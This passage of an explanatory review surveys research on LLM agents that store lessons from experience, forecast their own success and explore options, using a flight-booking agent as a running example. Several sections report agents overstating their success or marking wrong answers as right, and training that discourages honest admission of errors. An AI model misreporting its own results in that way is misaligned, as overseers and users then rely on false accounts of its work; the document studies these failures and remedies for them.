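- η is the probability that the agent then stores it.

A faulty lesson enters memory by this route with probability qαη, which is 18% if q = 0.5, α = 0.4 and η = 0.9. Deleting the original rule doesn't immediately change q, because the old records remain. Excluding those records would make q zero, and storing no lessons would make η zero. However, α also includes lessons that would have been faulty anyway, so qαη can be positive even if old errors aren't causing new ones.

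The direct evidence that harmful lessons lead to more harmful lessons is weak. Wang and colleagues labelled a lesson as harmful if test episodes that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than episodes that didn't. In most of six settings, lessons were more often harmful if they were based on episodes with a harmful lesson in the context. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld. But the same pattern would appear if an agent retrieved both the old and the new lesson mainly for hard tasks, so Wang and colleagues describe the result only as an association.

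The labels are also unreliable for rarely retrieved lessons, because a lesson needed only three retrievals to get a label. If half of all episodes succeed, a harmless lesson retrieved three times has a 50% chance of at most one success, which would get it labeled harmful. Such random errors are more likely to hide a real link than to create one, but they make the size of the gap hard to interpret. A stronger test would plant a known false rule, delete it, and count how often the agent writes it again.

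### Keeping records and discarding lessons

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps trajectories and outcomes but no lessons. Before each task, the agent retrieves up to five records and uses them in one of four ways:

- reading them as they are;
- extracting useful patterns of action from successes;
- writing a plan based on successes;
- writing warnings based on failures, with one success for contrast.

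It discards any new text after the episode. To choose among the four, it looks up the ten most similar past tasks and calculates a score for each option,

r̂ + 0.5 · √(ln 10 / n),

where n is the number of those ten tasks in which it used the option. The average reward r̂ counts 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, minus 0.05 if the option required an extra model call, and gives more weight to recent and similar tasks. The second term encourages the agent to try options it has rarely used. With equal weights, an option that succeeded in both of two tasks and required an extra call each time scores 0.95 + 0.54 = 1.49. Reading the records directly scores 0.75 + 0.38 = 1.13 if it succeeded in three of four tasks.

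In the main experiment, each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs, with the best result in each row in bold:

| Model and benchmark | Reflexion | Records only | Lessons only | Records and lessons | Records and temporary lessons |
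|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | **54.7** |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | **46.3** |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | **30.6** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | **96.0** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | **54.0** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | **52.6** |
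| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | **98.0** | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | **53.3** |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | **56.3** | 54.1 |
| Mean | 52.9 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | **59.9** |

Temporary lessons, which are written for one use, had the highest success rate in seven of the nine cases. Both exceptions involved Gemma, and both differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Adding stored lessons to the records lowered the average success rate by about four points, while writing temporary lessons raised it by more than six.

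A narrower experiment tests the effect of storage more directly. The agent used the same kinds of temporary guidance with and without storing the text for later tasks. Storage lowered the success rate in all four cases. With Llama, it fell from 54.7% to 26.7% in ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% in WebShop. With Qwen, it fell from 96.0% to 92.7% in ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 47.3% in WebShop.

Storing lessons was therefore harmful in these tests, perhaps because some lessons were false, because they took up context that more relevant records would have filled, or both. When GPT-5.5 vetted new lessons before storage, success in WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for the agent with lessons only. But adding these vetted lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%, which suggests that false content isn't the whole explanation.

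Part of the method's lead also depends on its settings. When the agent chooses among the four options, each logged outcome counts 0.998 times as much as the next one by default. Lowering this factor to 0.99 reduced Qwen's success in WebShop from 54.0% to 44.7%, below the 50.7% it achieved with records alone. The method also doesn't eliminate reproduction, because a temporary lesson still affects the episode and therefore its record. If the booking agent's records show only other airlines, a model can infer the false rule again for each new booking.

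### Keeping only lessons that pass tests

Tang and colleagues take the opposite approach: they store lessons, but only after testing them. Their method, Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, requires each lesson to state four things. One of their examples is for flight booking:

- Condition: the user asks for a round trip and gives the origin, destination and dates.
- Behaviour: before searching, select "round trip" and fill in both dates.
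- Expected effect: the search includes both dates and the round-trip setting.
- Verifier: a check of the booking database.

The agent applies the lesson temporarily to 40 test tasks. Eight are tasks where it should help. Another 16 are near misses, such as tasks that resemble the original but need different behaviour. The last 16 are tasks that the agent can already do. For each task x, Δ(x) is the verifier's score with the lesson minus its score without it. The agent stores the lesson only if

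Ĝ ≥ 0.03, F̂ ≤ 0.05 and D̂ ≤ 0.01.

Ĝ is the average of Δ on the eight similar tasks. F̂ is the share of near misses in which the score falls or the expected effect is missing. D̂ is the average loss on tasks already solved, counting gains as zero so that they can't offset losses. If each score is 0 or 1, a lesson must add at least one net success on the similar tasks and can't fail any of the 16 near misses, because one failure would make F̂ 6.25%, which is too high.

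A lesson that helps but fails some near misses is revised once. For example, one calendar rule was to edit an existing event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule", and it failed three of 16 near misses. The revised rule applied only when exactly one event matched and the user asked to change its time. It failed none of the near misses, but the average gain on similar tasks fell from 10.4 to 7.6 percentage points.

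A lesson can pass 16 out of 16 near misses and still have a failure rate well above the intended 5%. A lesson that fails on 10% of such cases has a 0.9¹⁶ = 19% chance of passing all 16. After 16 passes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 17%.

Tang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that accounts for this doubt. It requires using a lower confidence bound in place of Ĝ and upper bounds in place of the two measures of harm. Any lesson that passes then meets all three limits on the underlying population of test tasks, with a chosen probability such as 95%. But the system they tested used the raw averages, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

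The stricter rule would need far more tests. For three candidate lessons and a 5% overall error probability split equally among the three conditions, the formula requires about 206 near misses without a failure. With only eight similar tasks, it subtracts more than 3.9 from the average gain. That gain cannot exceed 1, so no lesson could pass. The tests must also not have been used to write or revise the lesson. If future bookings differ from the test tasks, the failure rate can exceed the bound.

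With DeepSeek-V3.1, 3.6% of accepted lessons turned out to be harmful, meaning that they lowered scores on separate tasks. The table shows how this changed when Tang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method:

| Version | Harmful accepted lessons | Success in WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| No tests on similar tasks | 8.2% | 36.8% |
| No tests on near misses | 10.6% | 37.4% |
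| No tests on tasks already solved | 8.1% | 38.2% |
| Language model as judge instead of a verifier | 9.4% | 36.7% |
| Free-text lessons without the four parts | 11.3% | 35.6% |

Improvement on similar tasks was a poor reason to accept a lesson. In one run, the agent accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. Another 101 improved similar tasks enough to pass but failed 23% of near misses on average, so a rule based only on improvement would have accepted nearly as many risky lessons as sound ones.

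The overall figure of 3.6% may not hold for every kind of task. The rate is higher on ten of 14 benchmarks, including 9.4% for airline customer service and 13.1% for a test of memory in long conversations. Even at 3.6%, an agent with 50 accepted lessons has an 84% chance of holding at least one harmful lesson, assuming lessons are harmful independently of one another. The method therefore keeps monitoring lessons after accepting them and stops retrieving those that often fail to have their expected effect.

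All of this depends on a verifier. Tang and colleagues exclude test tasks whose outcomes they can't check, and replacing verifiers with a language model more than doubled the share of harmful lessons, which fits models' tendency to overrate their own episodes. A booking database can show whether a return flight exists but not whether an employee prefers an early departure, so the method can't test a lesson about her preferences in the same way.

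### What happens over hundreds of tasks?

A memory that helps at first can later make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 450 programming tasks in sequence from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which ask agents to fix problems in real software. At intervals, they froze the memory and tested the agent on the first 50 tasks and on 50 unseen ones. With Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable routines, and ReasoningBank, which stores reasoning strategies, performance rose at first, then fell below the no-memory baseline on both sets while the memories kept growing.

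Their own system, Hippo, learns from eight attempts at each task. A language model judges every attempt and writes a reflection if the attempt failed or succeeded for the wrong reasons. Hippo compares the attempts to form a candidate lesson, then checks it against related lessons in memory. It can discard a duplicate, delete an outdated lesson, or add a new one that states when each piece of advice applies. If all eight attempts succeed for the right reasons, it leaves the memory unchanged.

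After 400 tasks, the agent with Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, compared with 62% and 60% for the best competing memory method. Its memory held 83 lessons, while Agent Workflow Memory had 270 entries and ReasoningBank had 665. A version of Hippo that added lessons but never merged or deleted them scored 72% and 66%, so merging and deleting account for 14 of the 24 points of Hippo's lead on early tasks and 16 of the 22 points on unseen tasks. All methods followed the same task order, so the experiment doesn't show how much that order affects when performance starts to decline.

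Song and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline: useful lessons become harder to retrieve as others accumulate, and the agent keeps reusing misleading ones. The experiment doesn't separate them. A further test on WebArena shows that how lessons originate matters as well as how many remain:

| How the agent forms and updates lessons | Success in WebArena |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Summarises each attempt separately, only adds lessons | 61.3% |
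| Compares attempts, only adds lessons | 70.1% |
| Compares attempts, repeatedly rewrites old lessons | 54.6% |
| Compares attempts, adds and deletes lessons (Hippo) | 72.9% |

Comparing attempts added almost nine points, more than three times the further gain from deletion. This fits the earlier calculation about the rejected card, where a second observation made the conclusion much safer. Repeatedly rewriting lessons gave worse results than having no memory, so revising old lessons can also introduce errors.

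One lesson came from a task in which the agent had to create a software project and add two members. Seven of eight attempts failed, some because the agent followed a link labelled "Invite team members" that led to documentation. The lesson described the correct page and how to confirm each member. With this lesson, the agent went from no successes in eight attempts on four similar tasks to eight out of eight. Song and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show a typical gain. Lessons from tasks in which every attempt had failed raised success by 3.3 points on average, compared with 23 points when most attempts had succeeded.

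Retrying can also help without memory. On four WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 73.6% of tasks, compared with 64.3% for a single attempt. Hippo averaged 71.8% per attempt on those sites. Retrying therefore does slightly better than Hippo if a developer has a verifier to pick out the successful attempt. A lesson becomes worthwhile when later tasks of the same kind need only one attempt, or when the agent can't safely repeat an action such as a payment.

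### How long does a repair last?

An agent that corrects a mistake in one episode may repeat it in a later one. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, using 185 tasks that a Qwen-based agent had previously failed. The tasks came from GAIA, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Claw-Eval, which simulates office services such as email and calendars. The agent encountered each task three times, with up to two full attempts per encounter.

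The Self-Direction method stores each lesson in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. After a failure, the agent writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour and trains an adapter on them, leaving the original model unchanged. On later tasks, it first tries without an adapter. If it fails, it loads the adapter from the earlier task with the most similar description and tries again.

Of the mistakes that Self-Direction repaired at the first encounter, 67.3% stayed repaired through the third. For an agent that simply retried, the figure was 42.9%. These percentages leave out mistakes that the agent never repaired. The full counts are less impressive:

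| | Retrying without lessons | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Past mistakes | 185 | 185 |
| Solved at the first encounter | 42 | 52 |
| Solved at all three encounters | 18 (9.7%) | 35 (18.9%) |

Self-Direction nearly doubled the number of lasting repairs, but about four in five past mistakes still recurred or never went away. The gain came mostly from GAIA, where lasting repairs rose from 7 to 20. On the other two benchmarks combined, they rose from 11 to 15. The retrying agent has no memory, so its 42.9% reflects easier tasks that succeed repeatedly without a lesson.

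Adapters also worked better than written lessons, with success on GAIA 10.3 points higher when a reflection was stored in an adapter instead of the context. Some lessons transferred to new tasks. Adapters trained on 28 easier GAIA tasks raised success on 86 harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%, while a plain second attempt reached 43%. But loading an adapter that didn't fit the task made the agent worse than the unmodified model. So lessons stored in weights can be applied too broadly, like written ones, and a developer can't read an adapter to find out what it will do.

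Self-Direction also must detect a failure before it uses a stored lesson. This suits a programming task with tests, but the booking agent could buy another wrong ticket before loading the adapter that might have prevented the mistake.

### Choosing a remedy

None of these papers compares its method directly with the others, and their benchmarks and models differ. Their requirements are easier to compare:

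| Method | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary lessons (Wang and colleagues) | The agent can retrieve enough relevant records | Writing useful guidance again for later tasks; 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for records alone |
| Tested lessons (Tang and colleagues) | A verifier exists, and test tasks resemble future ones | Up to 80 test episodes per lesson, 40 with it and 40 without |
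| Compared and merged lessons (Song and colleagues) | A model can judge reasoning, and the agent can repeat tasks safely | Eight attempts at each task it learns from |
| Lessons in adapters (Kansal and colleagues) | The agent detects failures, can retry, and runs on a model whose weights the developer can access | About 1.5 minutes of training on a data-centre chip and 85 MB of storage per lesson, plus the time to write examples |

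Wang and colleagues found that storing untested lessons was harmful, while Tang and colleagues and Song and colleagues had good results after testing lessons or comparing several attempts. The case for discarding lessons and the case for keeping them therefore conflict less than they seem to. For a company that has only its live booking system, temporary lessons are safest because they don't require repeated purchases. If the company has a realistic test copy, it can reasonably store lessons that prevent frequent or costly mistakes.

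Testing can also correct a false lesson that keeps the agent away from an airline whose payment page works. Tang and colleagues run each task with and without the lesson, so the agent could pay the airline in the run without it and reveal the mistake. But the test copy of the payment page has to behave like the real one, and someone has to repeat the test when the real page changes.

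## Do agents learn from experience how reliable they are?

An agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at predicting when it will succeed. Suppose the booking agent states 90% confidence in every booking while its success rate rises from 60% to 80%. Its overconfidence shrinks from 30 points to 10, but its AUROC stays at 0.5 because it gives successful and failed bookings the same confidence. Another agent might keep succeeding 60% of the time but learn that it succeeds on 90% of simple trips and 30% of complicated ones. If half its trips are simple and it states those figures, it is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.81, although it makes as many mistakes as before.

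Overconfidence can fall because a model succeeds more often, so a fall is weak evidence that the model has learned how reliable it is. *Blind Spots* compared Qwen3.5-9B with Tmax-9B, a version trained further on command-line tasks. On one set of these tasks, Tmax-9B was 16 points less overconfident. Most of that improvement came from the success rate, which rose from 42% to 55%, while the average forecast barely changed, from about 80% to 77%.

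### Forecasts before, during and after a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

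Working on a task didn't reliably improve models' forecasts of their own success. Ten models attempted 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence in episodes that later succeeded, which raised their AUROC, but their confidence in failing episodes slowly rose to a similar level. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

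Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave the forecasting to a separate agent built on the same model. It could read files but not run any code. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the average forecasts were far too high:

| Model | Actual success | Forecast before the work | Forecast after reading the finished code | Forecast after searching it for bugs |
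|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished code did, but the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewer's confidence. Telling the reviewer to search for bugs reduced overconfidence, but with GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the forecasts for good and bad code about equally, so subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would have had much the same effect.

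Doubts that arose during the work were no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% when a run was a quarter complete to 17% when it was three-quarters complete, which was below the actual success rate. The drop was slightly larger in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite for the Claude Sonnet models, which forecast their own success instead of watching another agent's unfinished run.

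In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tests agents on physical tasks, all eight models judged the outcome more accurately after attempting a task than before. They were still too optimistic, with calibration errors between 9% and 35%. Hindsight may have helped more here than in coding tasks because an agent can often see whether an object is in the right place, while code that looks correct can fail a hidden test.

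Overconfidence persists in much stronger models. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.35, while a constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.09.

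The selection of problems explains some of this gap. If forecasts contain random errors, the problems with the highest forecasts will tend to be those the model overrated. The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 problems it forecast at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. Both figures are imprecise because there were only nine successes.

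### Does failure make a model less confident?

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from their own failures. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. If the model accepted a contract, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. It could see all its earlier attempts and their results. Half of the contracts were for tasks the model could solve.

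The expected profit per contract is half the difference between the model's acceptance rate for solvable contracts and its acceptance rate for unsolvable ones. A model that accepts every contract therefore earns nothing on average, while one that accepts 80% of solvable contracts and 40% of unsolvable ones earns an average of $0.20 per contract.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting most contracts and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. But its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and its AUROC didn't improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at recognising which tasks it could do. Its earlier forecasts already contained some information about the tasks, and it profited from that information once it started declining contracts.

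Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were mostly consistent with their stated probabilities and an aversion to risk. To maximize average profit, a model should accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success, but these models required a higher chance. Their poor decisions came mainly from forecasts that were too high.

Every model remained overconfident after nine contracts, even though the instructions said that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. Some overconfidence is reasonable after so little evidence, but a forecast that hardly changes is harder to justify. A model that starts with a Beta(8,2) prior, which implies an 80% chance of success, should still forecast 67% after four successes and four failures. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning to stop models from solving the tasks before forecasting, so reasoning models may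 learn more from their past results.

A longer record can correct an agent's forecasts without changing how it does its tasks. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model solves a task and states its confidence. A program then finds the 50 most similar past episodes in which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates the share that succeeded. The model reads summaries of these episodes, including a lesson from each, and states a new confidence. The final estimate is the average of this new confidence and the past success rate. If the booking agent succeeded in 30 of the 50 episodes and now states 70%, the estimate is 65%.

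Zhang and colleagues tested this method on nine benchmarks with four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method's AUROC matched or beat that of agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons, with only one attempt at each task. On agent tasks, leaving out the 10% of episodes with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 points. But the method needs hundreds of past episodes with verified outcomes, and a 60% success rate estimated from only 50 similar cases has a standard error of about 7 points.

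### Rewarding accurate forecasts during training

A developer who can retrain the model can reward it for accurate forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the reward for each step is 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and Y is the outcome of the episode. The squared term is the Brier score, so the agent does best by stating its true probability of success. Training a Qwen2.5-7B agent this way in ALFWorld left its success rate at about 20% but reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that reduction came from learning that it usually fails. The agent also got better at ranking tasks by its chance of success at the first step, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. It didn't get better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task.

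*Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) tried to improve forecasts and performance together. The agent writes a database query, sees the result and marks its answer as right or wrong. In standard training, the model makes several attempts at each question, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, an attempt with a wrong answer gets a negative advantage even when the agent marks the answer as wrong, so training also discourages the agent from marking it as wrong.

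Zhu's method, RefGRPO, changes the reward to r + αc, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is 1 if the agent's mark matches the outcome and 0 otherwise, and α is the weight of this bonus. For a group of four attempts, one of each kind, the advantages are:

| Answer | Agent's mark | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | right | +1.00 | +1.09 |
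| Right | wrong | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| Wrong | wrong | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | right | −1.00 | −1.09 |

The honest admission still has a negative advantage here, but it is less negative than that of the false claim of success. The bonus matters more when all four answers are wrong. Without it, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If two of the four attempts admit the error, the bonus gives those two an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's weight α, so a small α has the same effect as a large one in such groups.

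This may help explain why a constant bonus can distract the model from its task. Zhu therefore sets α to 0.1 for the first two thirds of training and to 0 for the rest, so that the model first learns to judge its answers and then concentrates on getting them right. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and up to six turns per question, the results were:

| Weight α | Right answers | Correct marks |
|---|---|---|
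| 0 throughout | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| 0.1 throughout | 72.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.2 throughout | 71.5% | 77.4% |
| 0.1, then 0 | 72.9% | 76.3% |

A larger constant weight improved the marks but made the answers worse. Accuracy was highest with the changing weight, but the lead of 0.4 points is too small to show that the weight needs to change.

The 7B model's share of right answers rose from 68.7% to 75.1% with standard training and to 76.5% with RefGRPO. Of the answers it marked as wrong, 54% were actually right before training, 44% after standard training and only 8% after RefGRPO. The 8% figure overstates the improvement, because the model had almost stopped marking answers as wrong. Zhu's averages imply that after RefGRPO it marked about 2% of answers as wrong and caught only about 6% of its errors, compared with 7% and about 16% after standard training.

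The marks were more useful when the 3B model had a single turn. At least 98.7% of the answers it marked as wrong were wrong, and it detected up to 30% of its errors, compared with 26% after standard training. Zhu then continued training with the model's own marks as the only reward. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points when this training started from a RefGRPO model, but by only 0.5 points when it started from a standard one, which soon marked nearly every answer as correct, so its marks provided almost no information. All of these models have at most 7 billion parameters, and all the tasks are database queries.

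### Choosing what to try next

Uncertainty about which method works should also affect what an agent tries in its next episode. Suppose the booking agent knows from long experience that bookings through site A succeed 60% of the time. It has used site B once, and that booking failed. Unknown to the agent, site B's success rate is 80%.

If the agent considered all success rates for site B equally likely at the start, its estimate after one failure is 1/3. An agent that always uses the site with the higher estimate will never try site B again. The cost of this is called regret, the expected number of successes lost by not choosing the best option every time. Over T episodes,

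R_T = Tμ* − E[μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T],

where μ* is the success rate of the best option and μₜ is that of the option chosen in episode t. Staying with site A costs 0.2 successes per booking, or 20 over 100 bookings.

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, avoids getting stuck in this way. Before each booking, the agent draws a random success rate for each site from its current belief about that site. It uses the site with the higher draw, then updates its belief about that site with the outcome. Site A's rate is known, so its draw is always 0.6. After one failure, the draw for site B exceeds 0.6 with probability 0.4² = 16%, so the agent tries site B about once in six bookings. That probability falls to 6% if site B fails again and rises to 35% if it succeeds.

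The amount of evidence, as well as the estimate, affects how often the agent chooses a site. If site B had succeeded in nine of 28 attempts, the estimate would still be 1/3, but the agent would choose it only 0.15% of the time. A stated confidence of 33% doesn't distinguish these two cases. Posterior sampling also requires accurate records of outcomes, so an agent that marks its failures as successes may keep choosing the worse site.

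### How well do language models explore?

Early tests found that language models explored poorly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, had models choose repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. In many runs, the model stopped choosing the best option after a few rounds and never returned to it. This happened much more often than with posterior sampling or another standard algorithm. Longer runs can't fix the problem if the model never tries that option again.

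Some agents repeat an action that has just failed. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), seeing a failed tool call in the log makes a small model more likely to copy it, and this effect typically outweighs the effect of the error message by about seven to one. Deleting the failed call doesn't help a model that always picks its most likely output, because the deletion restores the context that produced the call, and the model makes the same call again. To prevent this, the new context has to differ from the original in some way other than containing the failed call.

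Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, don't rely on a model to explore of its own accord. They divide posterior sampling among three language models:

1. One keeps a written summary of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, and updates it after each episode.
2. Another reads the summary and proposes one plausible account of how the environment works.
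3. The last acts throughout the episode as if that account were true.

In a test with five options, where one succeeded 60% of the time and the others 40%, this agent had less regret over 100 rounds than ordinary posterior sampling. But it explored properly only when the researchers increased the randomness of the second model's output. With less randomness, that model tended to propose that the option with the most successes so far was the best.

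The agent also explored better than Reflexion and other language-model agents when guessing three-digit lock codes and the hidden words in Wordle. In a simulated customer-service task, it sometimes failed because the real fault wasn't on its initial list of possible causes. When the researchers made sure the list included the real fault, it did far better than the other agents, but a company can't do that for a new problem.

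Planning was another weak point. In RiverSwim, an agent can take a tiny reward nearby or swim against a current towards a large one. With three positions along the river, the method failed when it used GPT-4o, but with o1-mini it matched ordinary posterior sampling. It had trouble again on a longer river. Reflexion stopped trying to reach the large reward after several failed attempts to swim upstream.

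Later work suggests that reasoning helps models interpret evidence more than it helps them choose what evidence to collect. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) tested the two skills separately in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons to find the unusual one and is scored only on the final answer. An ideal player succeeds in 68% of games, and people and the best models in about 61%.

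Extended reasoning reduced losses from drawing poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from choosing uninformative buttons by only 3.0 points. Several reasoning models matched or exceeded people at drawing conclusions, but every model was worse than people at choosing buttons. The task isn't a direct test of regret, because pressing the wrong button carries no penalty.

*DORA Explorer* (2026) tries to improve exploration without training by using a schedule that moves from exploring to using the best-known option. A fixed schedule is simpler than posterior sampling, but the agent may have stopped exploring by the time something changes, such as an airline's website.

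### When a real user bears the cost

Regret adds up successes and failures over all episodes, so it doesn't show who pays for a trial. When the booking agent tries site B after one failure, it expects a 33% chance of success instead of 60%. If a failed booking costs $100, the trial costs the employee about $27 on average, and any benefit from what the agent learns goes to later travellers. Ordinary posterior sampling also ignores how many bookings remain, so it may try site B for the last booking of the year, when no later booking can benefit from the result.

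Such a trial is unacceptable if a failure could seriously harm someone who hasn't agreed to the risk, for example when the task involves a non-refundable ticket to an important meeting, a patient's medicine or the only copy of a file. Arumugam and Griffiths could let their agent propose wrong repairs because another language model played the customer, but a real customer who follows bad advice may lose data.

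The agent can often learn about site B without anyone losing money on the experiment. If it searches for fares on both sites but pays through site A, it learns whether site B has suitable flights, though not whether site B's payments work. A developer can test payments on a copy of the site or by buying refundable tickets with company money. If neither is possible, the agent should keep using site A and tell the travel manager that it is unsure about site B, so the manager can decide whether a trial is worth the cost.
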